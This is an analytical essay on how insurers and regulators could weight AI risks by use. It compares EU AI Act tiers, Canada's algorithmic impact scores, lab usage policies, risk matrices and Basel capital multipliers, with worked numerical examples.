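Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, doubt that insurers will make much use of tests or inspections. Their evidence comes from cyber insurance. In 2012 the US government hoped that cyber insurers would find out which security measures worked and offer discounts to companies that used them. Instead, most insurers came to rely on questionnaires and to set premiums by a company's revenue and industry. Questionnaires can miss weaknesses, because a company can truthfully answer that it uses two-step logins even if it forgot to turn them on for some old accounts.

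In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to do the same, because thorough assessments are expensive and customers can go to a competitor that asks fewer questions. They make an exception for autonomous vehicle crashes, which are frequent and hard to hide.

Trout, who works for a company that insures AI agents, replies that coarse measures such as a firm's size and sector are enough to keep claims in line with premiums. These measures also make a firm pay more when it deploys more AI in riskier sectors, even if they don't reward it for being careful. Insurers can also refuse cover to firms that lack particular protections, which doesn't require precise pricing.

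Schwarcz and Wolff accept that crude measures may keep insurers solvent, and Trout accepts that these measures may do little to encourage care. Revenue multiplied by a factor for the sector is a rough risk weight by use, so both sides in effect think that insurers can set one. They disagree about whether insurers can also price the safety of a particular deployment.

Even the claim about solvency needs qualifying, because cyber insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums when ransomware claims surged in 2019 and 2020. The insurers may have ranked those customers reasonably well by size and sector, but their overall prices had been far too low. A set of AI weights could have the same fault, with sensible ratios between uses but a base charge several times too small.

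Trout and colleagues offer some evidence that insurers benefit from assessing risk better. The best-performing quarter of large US cyber insurers paid out a much smaller share of their premiums in claims than the market as a whole, and the gap between the best and worst quarters of insurers widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020. However, they picked the best quarter by its results, so it would look better than average even if the insurers differed only in luck. They also cite a German survey in which insured businesses' cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years, against 250% for the whole economy. This could reflect the insurers' influence, or careful businesses may be more likely to buy insurance.

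In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) think that worries about insurability are exaggerated. They point out that cyber insurance also started small and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States, which shows that insurers can sell cover for a risk they measure poorly. For now, many insurers would rather not cover AI risks. CSIS cites an April 2026 report that US state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related losses from corporate policies.

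Better data would help whichever side is right. Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims, businesses consider how* (2026) argues that disclosure rules could let insurers price more kinds of AI risk. Schwarcz and Wolff want mandatory reporting of AI harms, and Trout and colleagues want it for severe incidents. The United States did not pass a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks until 2022, twenty years after California's first law on data breaches.

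## Drawing the lines between tiers

Someone who has rough starting weights for a list of AI uses can apply them as they are or round them into tiers. A continuous scale would charge a use with a weight of 26 slightly more than one with a weight of 24, while a scheme with four tiers would probably charge both the same.

The best argument for tiers is that sparse data can't support fine distinctions. Suppose every use had ten recorded losses and an accurate count of tasks. Two uses would have to differ in loss frequency by a factor of about 2.4 to be distinguishable with 95% confidence. If the riskiest use caused losses a hundred times as often as the safest, that would allow about five distinguishable steps between them. A hundred losses per use would allow about seventeen. Most AI uses have fewer than ten recorded losses, so three or four tiers is probably the most that anyone could defend.

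Tiers also suit regulatory requirements, which are often all-or-nothing. An insurance premium can rise by 3%, but a bank either has someone check every refused loan or it doesn't. A small firm can also look up whether its system is on a list more easily than it can estimate a loss rate.

Thin data is also an argument against tiers, because somebody has to decide which side of a line each use falls on. Suppose there are two tiers, with weights of 1 and 10, and the line between them is at 3. If a use has a true weight of 3, a 10% underestimate gives it a weight of 1 and a 10% overestimate gives it a weight of 10. On a continuous scale, the same errors would give it 2.7 or 3.3. Tiers do better for a use with a true weight of 1, because even an estimate of double that would leave it in the right tier. A line drawn through a cluster of similar uses would sort many of them by luck, so it makes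 sense to draw lines where there are few uses nearby. The gap between a chatbot that can promise small refunds and an agent that can move a company's money is a good place for one.

### One weight for every company

Basel I, the 1988 bank capital accord, shows how one tier can cover very different risks. It gave loans to all companies a risk weight of 100%, the highest of its main weights, so a bank needed €8 of capital for a €100 loan whether the borrower was one of the safest companies in the world or close to bankruptcy.

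The Basel II formula gives a rough idea of how much this mattered. For a two-and-a-half-year loan on which the bank would lose 45% in a default, the formula gives a risk weight of about 14% if the company has a 0.03% chance of defaulting within a year, and about 115% if the chance is 2%. So by the Basel Committee's later formula, the 100% tier contained risks that differed by a factor of about eight.

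Here is what this does to a bank's incentives, with invented profit margins:

| | Strong company | Weak company |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of default in a year | 0.03% | 2% |
| Margin on a €100 loan | €0.50 | €3.00 |
| Expected loss | €0.01 | €0.90 |
| Capital under Basel I | €8.00 | €8.00 |
| Return on that capital | 6% | 26% |
| Capital under the Basel II formula | €1.16 | €9.19 |
| Return on that capital | 42% | 23% |

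Under Basel I, the bank could quadruple its return on capital by lending to the weak company instead of the strong one, without needing extra capital. Under the Basel II formula, the strong company became the more attractive borrower.

Basel I also sorted governments by OECD membership, a poor measure of risk that the Committee presumably chose because it was easy to check. Loans to OECD governments got a 0% weight, while foreign-currency loans to other governments usually got 100%. When South Korea joined the OECD in December 1996, the capital a bank needed for a €100 foreign-currency loan to its government fell from €8 to nothing. A year later, the country needed a rescue from the International Monetary Fund.

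Tiers of legal duties create different incentives from tiers of capital charges. If two uses of AI carry the same duties, a firm has no regulatory reason to prefer the safer one. The cost of documentation and testing doesn't rise in proportion to use, so compliance may cost nearly as much for a tool that ranks 50 job applicants a year as for one that ranks five million, and therefore far more per applicant.

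### How the EU AI Act assigns tiers

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview of the law, describes four levels of risk. The top level contains nine banned practices, such as social scoring. Most of the Act's duties concern the second level, high-risk systems. The third level covers systems that must meet transparency rules, for instance by telling people they are talking to a chatbot. The fourth covers everything else, which the Act largely does not regulate.

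Article 6 provides two routes into the high-risk tier. One covers AI that is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or is itself such a product, if the product needs an outside body to certify it. The other covers uses listed in Annex III, which has eight areas:

- biometrics;
- critical infrastructure;
- education;
- employment;
- essential services, including credit;
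- law enforcement;
- migration and border control;
- justice and democratic processes.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that Annex III names particular uses within each area and that the list is exhaustive, so a system in one of these areas is high-risk under Annex III only if its use is listed. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) quotes the lending entry as covering systems meant "to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score".

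The tier depends on the provider's intended purpose, as stated in its instructions, marketing and technical documents, and not on the size of the loan. A system that scores people for a €500 overdraft is high-risk, while one that assesses only companies is not, even if it decides on loans of €50 million. The draft also leaves out the owner who personally guarantees a company's loan, because the company is the main beneficiary. These tiers are reasonable for a law that protects health, safety and fundamental rights, but an insurer who used them to set premiums would rank the two lending systems in the wrong order.

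Adding a human reviewer doesn't change the tier either. The European Commission reasons that a reviewer doesn't change what a system is for, and the high-risk tier already requires human oversight. A provider also can't avoid that tier by splitting a system into parts that look harmless, because the draft treats components, including cooperating AI agents, as a single system if they together influence a decision about someone.

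Article 6(3) does allow a listed use out of the tier if the system meets one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the year group applied for.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, without changing the outcome.
- It looks for patterns or anomalies in past decisions, such as a teacher's unusual grades, and doesn't replace or influence the earlier assessment without proper human review.
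- It prepares for an assessment, for example by finding the relevant legal provisions for an official.

Systems that profile people never qualify for the exemption. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate someone, for instance by predicting their reliability or economic situation. A tool that converts loan applications into searchable text could be exempt, but one that scores the applicants could not.

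The four conditions replace any direct measurement of risk. A provider doesn't have to show that its system rarely causes harm, and a good safety record wouldn't exempt a system that met none of the conditions. The provider makes the assessment itself, which gives it an incentive to put its system in a lower tier. It must document its reasoning, and Lewis Silkin (2026), a law firm, notes that national authorities may ask to see this documentation. The Commission had proposed to stop requiring exempt systems to appear in the EU's public database, but according to Cooley, another law firm, Parliament and the member states rejected this and only simplified the registration.

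### Criteria in place of losses

Annex III can change without a new law. Article 7 lets the Commission add a use if it falls within one of the eight areas and poses a risk at least as great as the uses already listed. To judge this, the Commission must consider eleven criteria, several of which resemble the quantities that an insurer would want:

| What an insurer would measure | What Article 7 considers |
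|---|---|
| Exposure | How widely people use the system, or are likely to |
| Past losses | Harm already caused, and significant concerns backed by reports or documented allegations |
| Severity | How intense the harm could be, how many people it could affect, and whether they could easily reverse it |
| Effect of safeguards | How autonomous the system is, and whether a person can override it |

The Commission must also consider criteria that have no equivalent in a premium: whether the people affected can avoid the system, how much less power they have than the firm using it, whether existing law already protects them, and how large the benefits are.

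The Act doesn't say how much each criterion counts, so two careful officials could apply all eleven to the same use and disagree. Comparing a new use with those already on the list is still much easier than estimating its losses from scratch, but any mistakes in the original list carry over to later additions. The Commission reviews the list every year. It can remove a use only if it finds that the use no longer poses a significant risk and that removing it wouldn't lower the overall level of protection.

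The requirement to stay within the eight areas is more limiting. An agent that pays suppliers' invoices could cause enormous financial losses, but the Commission couldn't add it because ordinary business payments don't fall within any of the areas.

### Tiers without duties, for now

The high-risk duties do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the duties were due to start. It postponed the duties for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

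The regulation gives two main reasons for the delay. Many member states had not set up the authorities to enforce the rules, and the technical standards telling firms in the high tier how to comply were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps up to date, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards, on quality management.

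The regulation also moved one of the lines between tiers. AI that only assists users, improves performance or adds convenience no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

The guidelines are late as well. The European Commission was supposed to issue them by 2 February 2026, according to the law firm Arendt. It published a draft on 19 May, and the consultation closed on 23 July, but no final version had appeared by early December. Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, reports that the Commission plans to adopt one by the end of the year. Even the final guidelines won't be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act.

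### Canada's points system

Canada uses a score instead of a list. Since 2019, its *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has required federal departments to complete a questionnaire, the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, before they automate decisions about the public. Most of its roughly one hundred questions are about risk, including the type of decision, the data, how long the effects would last and how reversible they would be. The rest are about mitigation, such as consultation, testing for bias and ways to appeal.

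Each answer earns points, and the risk points as a share of the maximum give a raw score. If the department earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points, it can take 15% off the raw score. Otherwise it gets no reduction. The result determines the level:

| Final score | Level | Who makes the final decision | Who must approve the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–25% | I | The system may | No special approval |
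| 26–50% | II | The system may | No special approval |
| 51–75% | III | A person must | The department's deputy head |
| 76–100% | IV | A person must | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

A points system can assign a tier to a new kind of use immediately, whereas the EU has to amend its list. It can also add up several moderate concerns, none of which would put a use in a high tier on its own. But the three cut-offs that turn scores into tiers bring back the problem of jumps. The mitigation credit also has a jump, because a department with 79% of the mitigation points gets no reduction and one with 80% gets the full reduction.

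The 15% credit moves a system down a level only if its raw score is just above a cut-off, roughly from 26% to 29%, 51% to 58% or 76% to 88%. For a system with a raw score of 65%, excellent safeguards bring the score down to about 55%, which is still Level III. The department may still have other good reasons to adopt the safeguards.

### One loan screener under both regimes

Suppose a public agency that lends to individuals uses AI to score applicants. The system recommends whom to refuse, and an official approves each refusal.

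In the EU, this system would be high-risk because its purpose matches the Annex III entry on creditworthiness. The exemption isn't available because scoring people's reliability counts as profiling. The system would be high-risk even with the official's signature and a perfect record.

In Canada, the system's level would depend on the agency's answers. Suppose its raw score is 55%. With weak safeguards, it would be in Level III, and a person would have to make every final decision. If the agency earned 80% of the mitigation points, the score would fall to about 47% and the system would drop to Level II, where it may refuse applicants on its own. Credit for other safeguards can therefore remove the requirement that a person make the final decision, which is one of the most important safeguards. This would be sensible if the mitigation points measured how well the safeguards work, but many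 of them reward having a process, such as consulting lawyers or documenting the data, which an agency could do without making its system any more accurate.

If the agency lent only to companies, the EU classification would change completely, because the system would no longer evaluate natural persons. The Canadian score would probably change by a few points.

The EU's approach looks better for uses legislators already understand, because the tier is predictable and the firm can't improve it by filling in more forms. Canada's looks better for uses nobody foresaw. The two could be combined, with a list for known uses and a questionnaire for everything else.

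### Laboratories' own lines

AI laboratories draw some lines by use. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 listed legal and medical advice, insurance, hiring, and financial decisions such as loan approvals among its high-risk uses. For these uses, a qualified professional had to review any output that went directly to consumers, and the firm had to disclose that it was using AI. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 prohibited automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as credit, housing, employment and medicine without human review. Adding a human reviewer could therefore make a banned use permissible under OpenAI's policy, but it can't take a use out of the high-risk tier under the EU's draft guidelines.

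These policies can also affect the legal tier. Under the European Commission's draft, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Banning credit scoring in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if the provider's marketing showed the system scoring borrowers.

AI labs draw other lines by what a model can do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracked three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reached the "High" threshold if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It reached "Critical" if it could open unprecedented routes to such harm. A "High" model needed strong safeguards before release, and a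 "Critical" one also needed them during development.

A capability threshold applies to a model however its customers use it. This would be wasteful if customers reliably kept to their stated use, but someone planning an attack would not describe it honestly on a form. Tiers by capability are therefore clearly better for deliberate misuse of a very capable model. Tiers by use work best for harms that arise during the intended use, such as unfair loan refusals.

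Neither kind of threshold depends on loss data. A laboratory tests a model for dangerous capabilities before anyone has used it, and can't wait for a catastrophe before calibrating the threshold. It can also change the threshold on its own, and laboratories have revised their frameworks several times.

### When scores aren't quantities

Many organisations assign tiers with a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Each cell has a colour or a rating. A common version numbers the rows and columns from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two numbers.

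The trouble is that these numbers are usually ordinal, which means that they show an order but not the distance between steps. Suppose each step on both scales stands for a tenfold increase. Here are two uses of AI, with invented figures:

| | Answering refund queries | Ordering office supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of losses | 1 in 1,000 tasks (score 5) | 1 in 100,000 tasks (score 3) |
| Average loss | €100 (score 1) | €1,000 (score 2) |
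| Product of the scores | 5 | 6 |
| Expected loss per task | €0.10 | €0.01 |

The matrix ranks office supplies as riskier, although refund queries have ten times the expected loss. When every step represents the same ratio, adding the scores is correct and gives 6 for refund queries and 5 for office supplies. If the steps are uneven or undefined, neither adding nor multiplying is reliable.

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox is the best-known critic of these grids. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), he showed that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. The rest share a rating or get a misleading one. He also showed that a matrix can be "worse than useless" when frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe.

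Cox's example of this uses a two-by-two grid, with likelihood and severity both running from 0 to 1 and dividing lines at 0.5. A hazard is "low" if both values are below 0.5, and "medium" if only one is. Suppose that the likelihood of every hazard is 0.75 minus its severity. A hazard with a severity of 0.1 has a likelihood of 0.65, so the matrix rates it medium, but its expected loss is only 0.065. A hazard with a severity of 0.35 has a likelihood of 0.4 and is rated low, but its expected loss is 0.14. Every medium hazard in this example has a smaller expected loss than every low one, so using the ratings to choose the larger risk would be worse than choosing at random.

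This pattern is a concern for AI. Chatbots make many minor mistakes, while an agent with access to a bank account may make very few but very expensive ones.

Defenders of risk matrices mostly accept the mathematics but disagree about what a matrix is for. *What's Right with Risk Matrices?*, by the risk consultant Julian Talbot, presents them as a communication tool that helps people discuss risks and set priorities. Nijs Jan Duijm's *Recommendations on the Use and Design of Risk Matrices* (2015) treats many of the faults as design problems, including how scores relate to the scaling of the categories.

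Both replies are reasonable, but they support only limited use of the matrix. A laboratory could use a matrix to choose which twenty of its two hundred deployments to examine first, as long as it labelled the bands with real frequencies and amounts. It shouldn't use the scores to set a charge, because if it knows the frequencies and amounts well enough for that, it can multiply them directly.

Another response is not to calculate a total. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes research ethics advice that Alessandro Mantelero prepared for a European Commission team. The advice is not official guidance. The method rates the risk to each fundamental right separately as low, medium, high or very high. It doesn't turn the ratings into numbers or average them, so low risks to other rights can't offset a very high risk of discrimination.

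The drawback is that the method often can't rank two systems. If one poses a very high risk to equal treatment and a low risk to all other rights, and another poses a medium risk to every right, somebody still has to decide which is worse. An ethics panel can work without a ranking because it judges one project at a time. So can a bank assessing its own loan screener, an assessment the AI Act will require from 2 December 2027. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is taking comments on a template for these assessments until 15 January 2027. An insurer has to compare the two systems because it must set a price for covering each.

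Cox's criticism also applies to Canada's points. Officials set them by judgement, not from data on losses, so a system that scores 60% isn't necessarily twice as risky as one that scores 30%. This does little harm while departments use the score only to choose one of four levels, but an insurer that multiplied its premium by the score would be treating a ranking as a measure of how much risk each system carries.

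## Multipliers as a margin for error

An insurer might set a multiplier of 1.5 for loan screening because that use causes 1.5 times the losses of a similar one, or because it has seen only a handful of claims and wants a margin for error. In the first case, the multiplier should stay at about 1.5 as more claims come in. In the second, it should fall towards 1. An insurer that records only the product of all its multipliers won't know which ones to lower.

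### Factors that describe the risk

Trout and colleagues' premium formula, which gave about €1.60 per loan application, multiplies six terms. Five of them (severity, probability, exposure, system and sector) describe the risk. The sixth, the accumulation loading, is harder to classify because it reflects a real feature of the risk, but Trout and colleagues call it the most uncertain part of the price. They think accumulation risk is currently low, or manageable through exclusions, so a large loading today would mostly be a margin for error.

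They give no values for the sector factor, saying only that, all else equal, an agent in financial services is riskier than the same agent managing a shop's stock, because its errors can lead to regulatory action, fiduciary liability and market losses. But these are mostly reasons each claim would cost more, which severity already covers, so the factor could double count them, as in the loan example.

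Double counting can also happen when every factor comes from accurate data. Suppose agents acting alone lose €2 per task and supervised agents lose €1, whatever the sector. In finance, all the insured agents act alone, while in retail a person approves every action. An insurer will find that losses per task are twice as high in finance as in retail, and twice as high for agents acting alone as for supervised agents. Multiplying the two factors gives a finance agent acting alone a weight of 4, when the correct weight is 2.

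A partial overlap can still make the combined weight far too high. If 90% of finance agents and 10% of retail agents act alone, the sector factor is 1.73 and the combined weight is 3.45.

Actuaries usually deal with this by estimating all the factors together, using a regression that compares autonomous agents with supervised ones within each sector. The regression requires loss records for supervised agents in finance and autonomous ones in retail, and hardly any exist. Until they do, it seems safer to use few factors and leave out any whose cause another factor already covers.

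Because the formula multiplies six terms, errors compound even when the factors don't overlap. If each term is off by a factor of 1.5 in a random direction, the premium will typically be off by a factor of about 2.7. If all six err in the same direction, it will be off by a factor of about 11. Safety margins compound too. If six people each add 20% to their own term to be safe, the premium roughly triples without anyone having chosen that overall margin.

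*Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a multiplier of almost exactly that size in a simulated AI insurance market. The simulation covers 300 firms over 300 days, with a language model deciding whether each firm adopts AI and buys cover. Insurers' quotes start from expected losses, a charge for stress losses, and expenses. The simulation multiplies that starting figure by a capital load, several factors for market conditions, and an overall pricing multiplier of 2.95. The capital load alone adds 85% to 95% for private insurers, so even in calm conditions they quote at least 5.5 times the starting figure.

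Some of these factors overlap. If the largest private insurer's capital fell to 40% of its initial level, two factors for weak solvency would multiply its prices by 1.75 and by 1.28, raising them by 124% in total for a single cause.

Insurance still raised the share of simulated firms using AI from 75% to 84%. These firms would buy cover at these prices, but that doesn't show that the prices are right. Yuan and colleagues chose 2.95 as a calibration setting and varied it between 2.65 and 3.25. They didn't estimate it from AI claims, so it isn't evidence of how large a margin real AI insurance needs.

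### Basel's factor of 3

Bank regulators have openly used a multiplier of 3 as a margin for error. In 1996 the Basel Committee agreed to let banks use their own models to set capital against losses from trading in shares, bonds, currencies and commodities. The models estimate value-at-risk, here the loss that a bank should exceed in only 1% of ten-day periods. A bank had to hold capital equal to its average estimate over the past 60 days multiplied by at least 3, or its latest estimate if that was higher. With a multiplier of 3, an average of €10 million meant €30 million of capital.

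The Deutsche Bundesbank's *Banks' internal risk management models and their prudential recognition* (1998) gives two reasons for the multiplier: even the best model rests on assumptions that only approximate reality, and neither banks nor supervisors had much experience of using such models to set capital. Both reasons apply to AI today, but neither explains why the multiplier should be 3 rather than 2 or 5. *The Cost of Conservatism* (Danielsson, Hartmann and de Vries, 1998) says people saw the choice of 3 as a somewhat arbitrary political compromise until Gerhard Stahl offered a theoretical justification in 1997.

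Stahl's argument asks how wrong a model could be if it had the right average and standard deviation but the wrong shape. Many banks assumed that gains and losses follow a normal distribution, in which only 1% of outcomes are worse than 2.33 standard deviations below the average. Chebyshev's inequality gives a limit for any distribution with a finite variance: at most 1/k² of outcomes can be k or more standard deviations from the average, counting both directions. If gains and losses are symmetric, at most half of that can be on the loss side. Setting this equal to 1% gives:

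1/(2k²) = 0.01

k = √50 ≈ 7.07

The worst possible 1% loss is therefore 7.07/2.33, or about 3 times what the normal model estimates.

The answer depends on what else one is willing to assume. Barrieu and Scandolo (2013), in *Assessing Financial Model Risk*, give the exact limit when losses need not be symmetric. Mercadier and Strobel (2021), in *A one-sided Vysochanskii-Petunin inequality with financial applications*, derive a lower one for distributions with a single peak:

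| Assumption about the shape | Worst 1% loss, in standard deviations | Multiple of the normal estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.33 | 1 |
| Single peak | 6.59 | 2.8 |
| Symmetric | 7.07 | 3.0 |
| None | 9.95 | 4.3 |

Mercadier and Strobel suggest that a multiplier between 2 and 3 could be enough if the distribution of losses has a single peak. They compared their limit with the daily share returns of 1,748 companies, and the actual 1% loss never exceeded it in over ten million rolling windows.

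Danielsson and colleagues objected that Stahl's argument assumes that almost nothing is known about financial returns, when in fact a lot is. Very large losses are more common than a normal distribution implies, and their pattern is fairly predictable. The three economists compared a normal model with one fitted to the tail, using 500 random portfolios of US shares over 1,000 days. Losses should exceed an accurate model's 99% estimate on ten of those days. They exceeded the normal model's estimate on an average of 16 days and the tail model's on 8. For rarer losses, where an accurate model would average half a day, the normal model averaged 3.6 days and the tail model 0.6. A bank that adopted the more accurate tail model would still have had to multiply its estimate by 3. Danielsson and colleagues wanted a lower factor, with heavier penalties for models that performed badly.

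They also found a second margin that had gone largely unnoticed. Regulators let banks convert a one-day loss estimate into a ten-day one by multiplying it by √10, or 3.16. That multiplier is right for a normal distribution, but too high for very large losses when the distribution has a fat tail. The tail index measures how quickly large losses become rarer. With an index of 4, the right multiplier would be the fourth root of 10, or 1.78, so the bank would be holding almost 80% too much capital even before it applied the factor of 3.

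Events soon supported the regulators' position. Danielsson and colleagues wrote in January 1998, and by October the Bundesbank reported that swings in market volatility had ended the debate over the size of the factor. In 2009 the Basel Committee added a second value-at-risk charge, based on a year of severe market stress, with its own multiplier of at least 3.

The case for using the multiplier of 3 for AI is weak, because Stahl's argument depends on a reliable standard deviation. Suppose an agent that pays invoices makes small errors costing about €100,000 a month, with a standard deviation of €20,000, and also has a 2% chance each month of a €10 million fraud. Two years of data would have a 62% chance of containing no fraud. The insurer would then estimate that losses exceed about €147,000 in the worst 1% of months. Multiplying by 3 would give €440,000, less than a twentieth of the loss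 from one fraud. Chebyshev's inequality holds only for the true standard deviation, which is about seventy times the recorded one.

Stahl also considered that the variance might have risen without the bank noticing. This could easily happen with AI, because a provider can replace the model halfway through the record. A multiplier of 3 would cover a moderate increase in variance but not a new kind of failure.

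### Raising the factor when forecasts fail

The Basel Committee also made the multiplier depend on how well a bank's model had performed. Under the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), which later rules superseded, a bank compared each day's loss with the model's one-day estimate for the past 250 trading days. A day on which the loss exceeded the estimate counted as a miss. An accurate 99% model should miss 2.5 times on average. The number of misses determined a surcharge:

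| Misses in 250 days | Surcharge | Resulting factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0 | 3.00 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 3.40 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 3.50 |
| 7 | 0.65 | 3.65 |
| 8 | 0.75 | 3.75 |
| 9 | 0.85 | 3.85 |
| 10 or more | 1.00 | 4.00 |

The surcharge was meant to bring a weak model back up to the 99% standard. Five misses in 250 days suggest that the model covers only 98% of days. In a normal distribution, the 99% loss is about 1.14 times the 98% loss, so the base factor of 3 has to rise to about 3.4. The Basel Committee warned that fat tails could require a larger increase. German supervisors could also raise the base factor to 4 for weaknesses in a bank's methods or organisation. With the surcharge added, the factor for the worst acceptable model could reach 5.

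Even with 250 tests a year, luck strongly affects the result. An accurate model has an 11% chance of missing five or more times and receiving an undeserved surcharge. A model that misses twice as often as it should has a 44% chance of missing four or fewer times and receiving no surcharge. The Basel Committee recognised this problem, so it used a range of surcharges instead of a single pass mark.

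An AI use with two years of data would give far fewer tests. An insurer that forecast its losses each month would have 24 results, and an accurate 99% forecast would miss 0.24 times on average. Under the Basel Committee's statistical rule, one miss would raise doubts about the model and three would almost certainly mean it was wrong. But a forecast that missed twice as often as it should would still have a 62% chance of no misses in 24 months. Danielsson and Zhou (2017) found that risk forecasts are extremely uncertain in small samples even for financial data, which are much more plentiful.

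A better use of the idea would be for a bank to forecast how many mistakes its loan screener will make each day and have staff check a random sample of decisions. Two years would give about 500 working days of results, and the insurer could raise its multiplier if mistakes kept exceeding the forecast. This would test the estimated frequency of ordinary errors quite well, but not the estimate for a rare catastrophe. The Basel Committee's calculation also treats each day as independent, but one bad software update could push mistakes above the forecast for a week. An insurer should probably treat that week as one piece of evidence.

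The size of the surcharge also matters. With a base multiplier of 3 and a maximum of 4, a bank with the best model needs only a quarter less capital than one with the worst. A base of 1.5 with surcharges up to 4 would give firms a much stronger reason to forecast accurately.

### The Internal Loss Multiplier

A third device adjusts a bank's required capital for its past operational losses, from causes such as fraud, system failures and human error. The Basel Committee adopted it in 2017, when it stopped letting banks use their own models for this kind of risk. The Committee's *OPE25 Standardised approach* lists discrimination, faulty models and data-entry mistakes among the causes, so it already covers many of the ways a bank's AI systems could lose money.

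The calculation starts with the Business Indicator Component (BIC), which is a charge based on the bank's size. It is 12% of the first €1 billion of an income-based measure, 15% of the next €29 billion and 18% of anything above that. The Loss Component (LC) is 15 times the bank's average annual operational losses over the past ten years. The Internal Loss Multiplier (ILM) compares the two:

ILM = ln( e − 1 + (LC/BIC)^0.8 )

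capital requirement = BIC × ILM

Here ln is the natural logarithm and e is about 2.718. If a bank has no losses, the multiplier is ln(1.718), or 0.54. If LC equals BIC, the multiplier is ln(e), or 1. If LC is twice BIC, then 2^0.8 is 1.74 and the multiplier is 1.24.

For a bank whose income measure is €2 billion, BIC is €120 million plus €150 million, or €270 million. The bank would have a multiplier of 1 if it lost an average of €18 million a year. The other rows show how the requirement changes with its losses:

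| Average annual losses | LC/BIC | Multiplier | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.54 | €146 million |
| €18 million | 1 | 1.00 | €270 million |
| €36 million | 2 | 1.24 | €335 million |
| €180 million | 10 | 2.08 | €562 million |

The multiplier serves both purposes. It reflects a difference between banks, since past losses are some guide to future ones, but the logarithm limits how far a bank's own record can move the requirement. In credibility theory, the weight given to that record is called Z. Here Z is 0.46 for a bank with no losses but only 0.24 for a bank with double the expected losses. A clean record therefore counts for more than a bad one, which is an odd choice for a rule meant to protect against large losses.

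A bank with less than five years of good data normally can't use its losses to calculate its capital requirement, which then equals BIC. Supervisors can make an exception if they believe the losses are representative and the resulting multiplier would be above 1, so a short record can raise the requirement but not lower it.

This asymmetry would make sense for AI, because several large losses in two years are good evidence that an invoice agent is unsafe, while two years without one are only weak evidence that it is safe. Under the rule, an AI use with two years of data would keep its starting weight unless its record was bad enough to raise it. The rest of the rule suits AI less well. By the time an AI use had ten years of data, most of it would come from models that nobody runs any more. The rule also ignores events that cost less than €20,000, a threshold that supervisors may raise to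 €100,000 for larger banks. A bank would not count a payment as small as the one Air Canada made to its misinformed customer, or even a thousand such payments unless it had to group them as a single event.

The multiplier also applies to a whole bank, not to a single use. If the bank in the table had a multiplier of 1 and its loan screener then caused a €3 million loss, its capital requirement would rise by about €1.3 million. That gives the bank a modest reason to be careful with the screener, but it doesn't help anyone compare loan screening with other uses.

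National regulators can fix the multiplier at 1, which removes past losses from the calculation. ORX, an association of financial firms that share data on operational risk, tracks nine jurisdictions' choices. Australia, the EU and the United Kingdom have decided to exclude past losses, and a US proposal from September 2024 would do the same. Canada, Switzerland, Singapore and India have decided to include them, and South Africa has proposed to.

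According to ORX, the UK regulator gave three reasons. First, the logarithm makes capital rise too slowly for banks with very large losses, which supervisors can deal with better through their other powers. Second, operational losses consist largely of rare and very different events, which are poor predictors of one another. Third, old losses become less informative as a bank's business changes, yet the formula gives a loss from nine years ago the same weight as one from last year. *Does Basel's op risk internal loss multiplier add up?* reports that Travis Hill, then vice-chair of the FDIC, a US bank regulator, suspected that an earlier proposal "overstates our ability to understand and predict operational risk".

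The second and third reasons apply even more strongly to AI, which changes faster than banking and has fewer recorded losses. But with the multiplier fixed at 1, the formula would require two banks of the same size to hold the same capital even if one lost ten times as much every year. A regulator that fixed the multiplier for AI would need some other way to deal with firms whose systems kept failing.

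### Fitting the margin to the data

None of the three devices sets the margin by the amount of data behind an estimate, although this is easy to do for frequency. Suppose that losses occur independently at a steady rate. The insurer can ask how high the true rate would have to be for so few losses to have only a 5% chance, and divide the answer by the rate it observed:

| Losses on record | Multiplier for frequency |
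|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 1.2 |

A factor of 3 is about right for a use with two recorded losses but much too high for one with a hundred. A firm that shared more data would get a smaller margin, which answers part of Danielsson and colleagues' complaint that better models earned no reward. The insurer should apply this margin once, to its best estimate of frequency, and add no extra caution to the other terms in the premium. If it has already moved the estimate towards a cautious starting weight, it needs a smaller margin.

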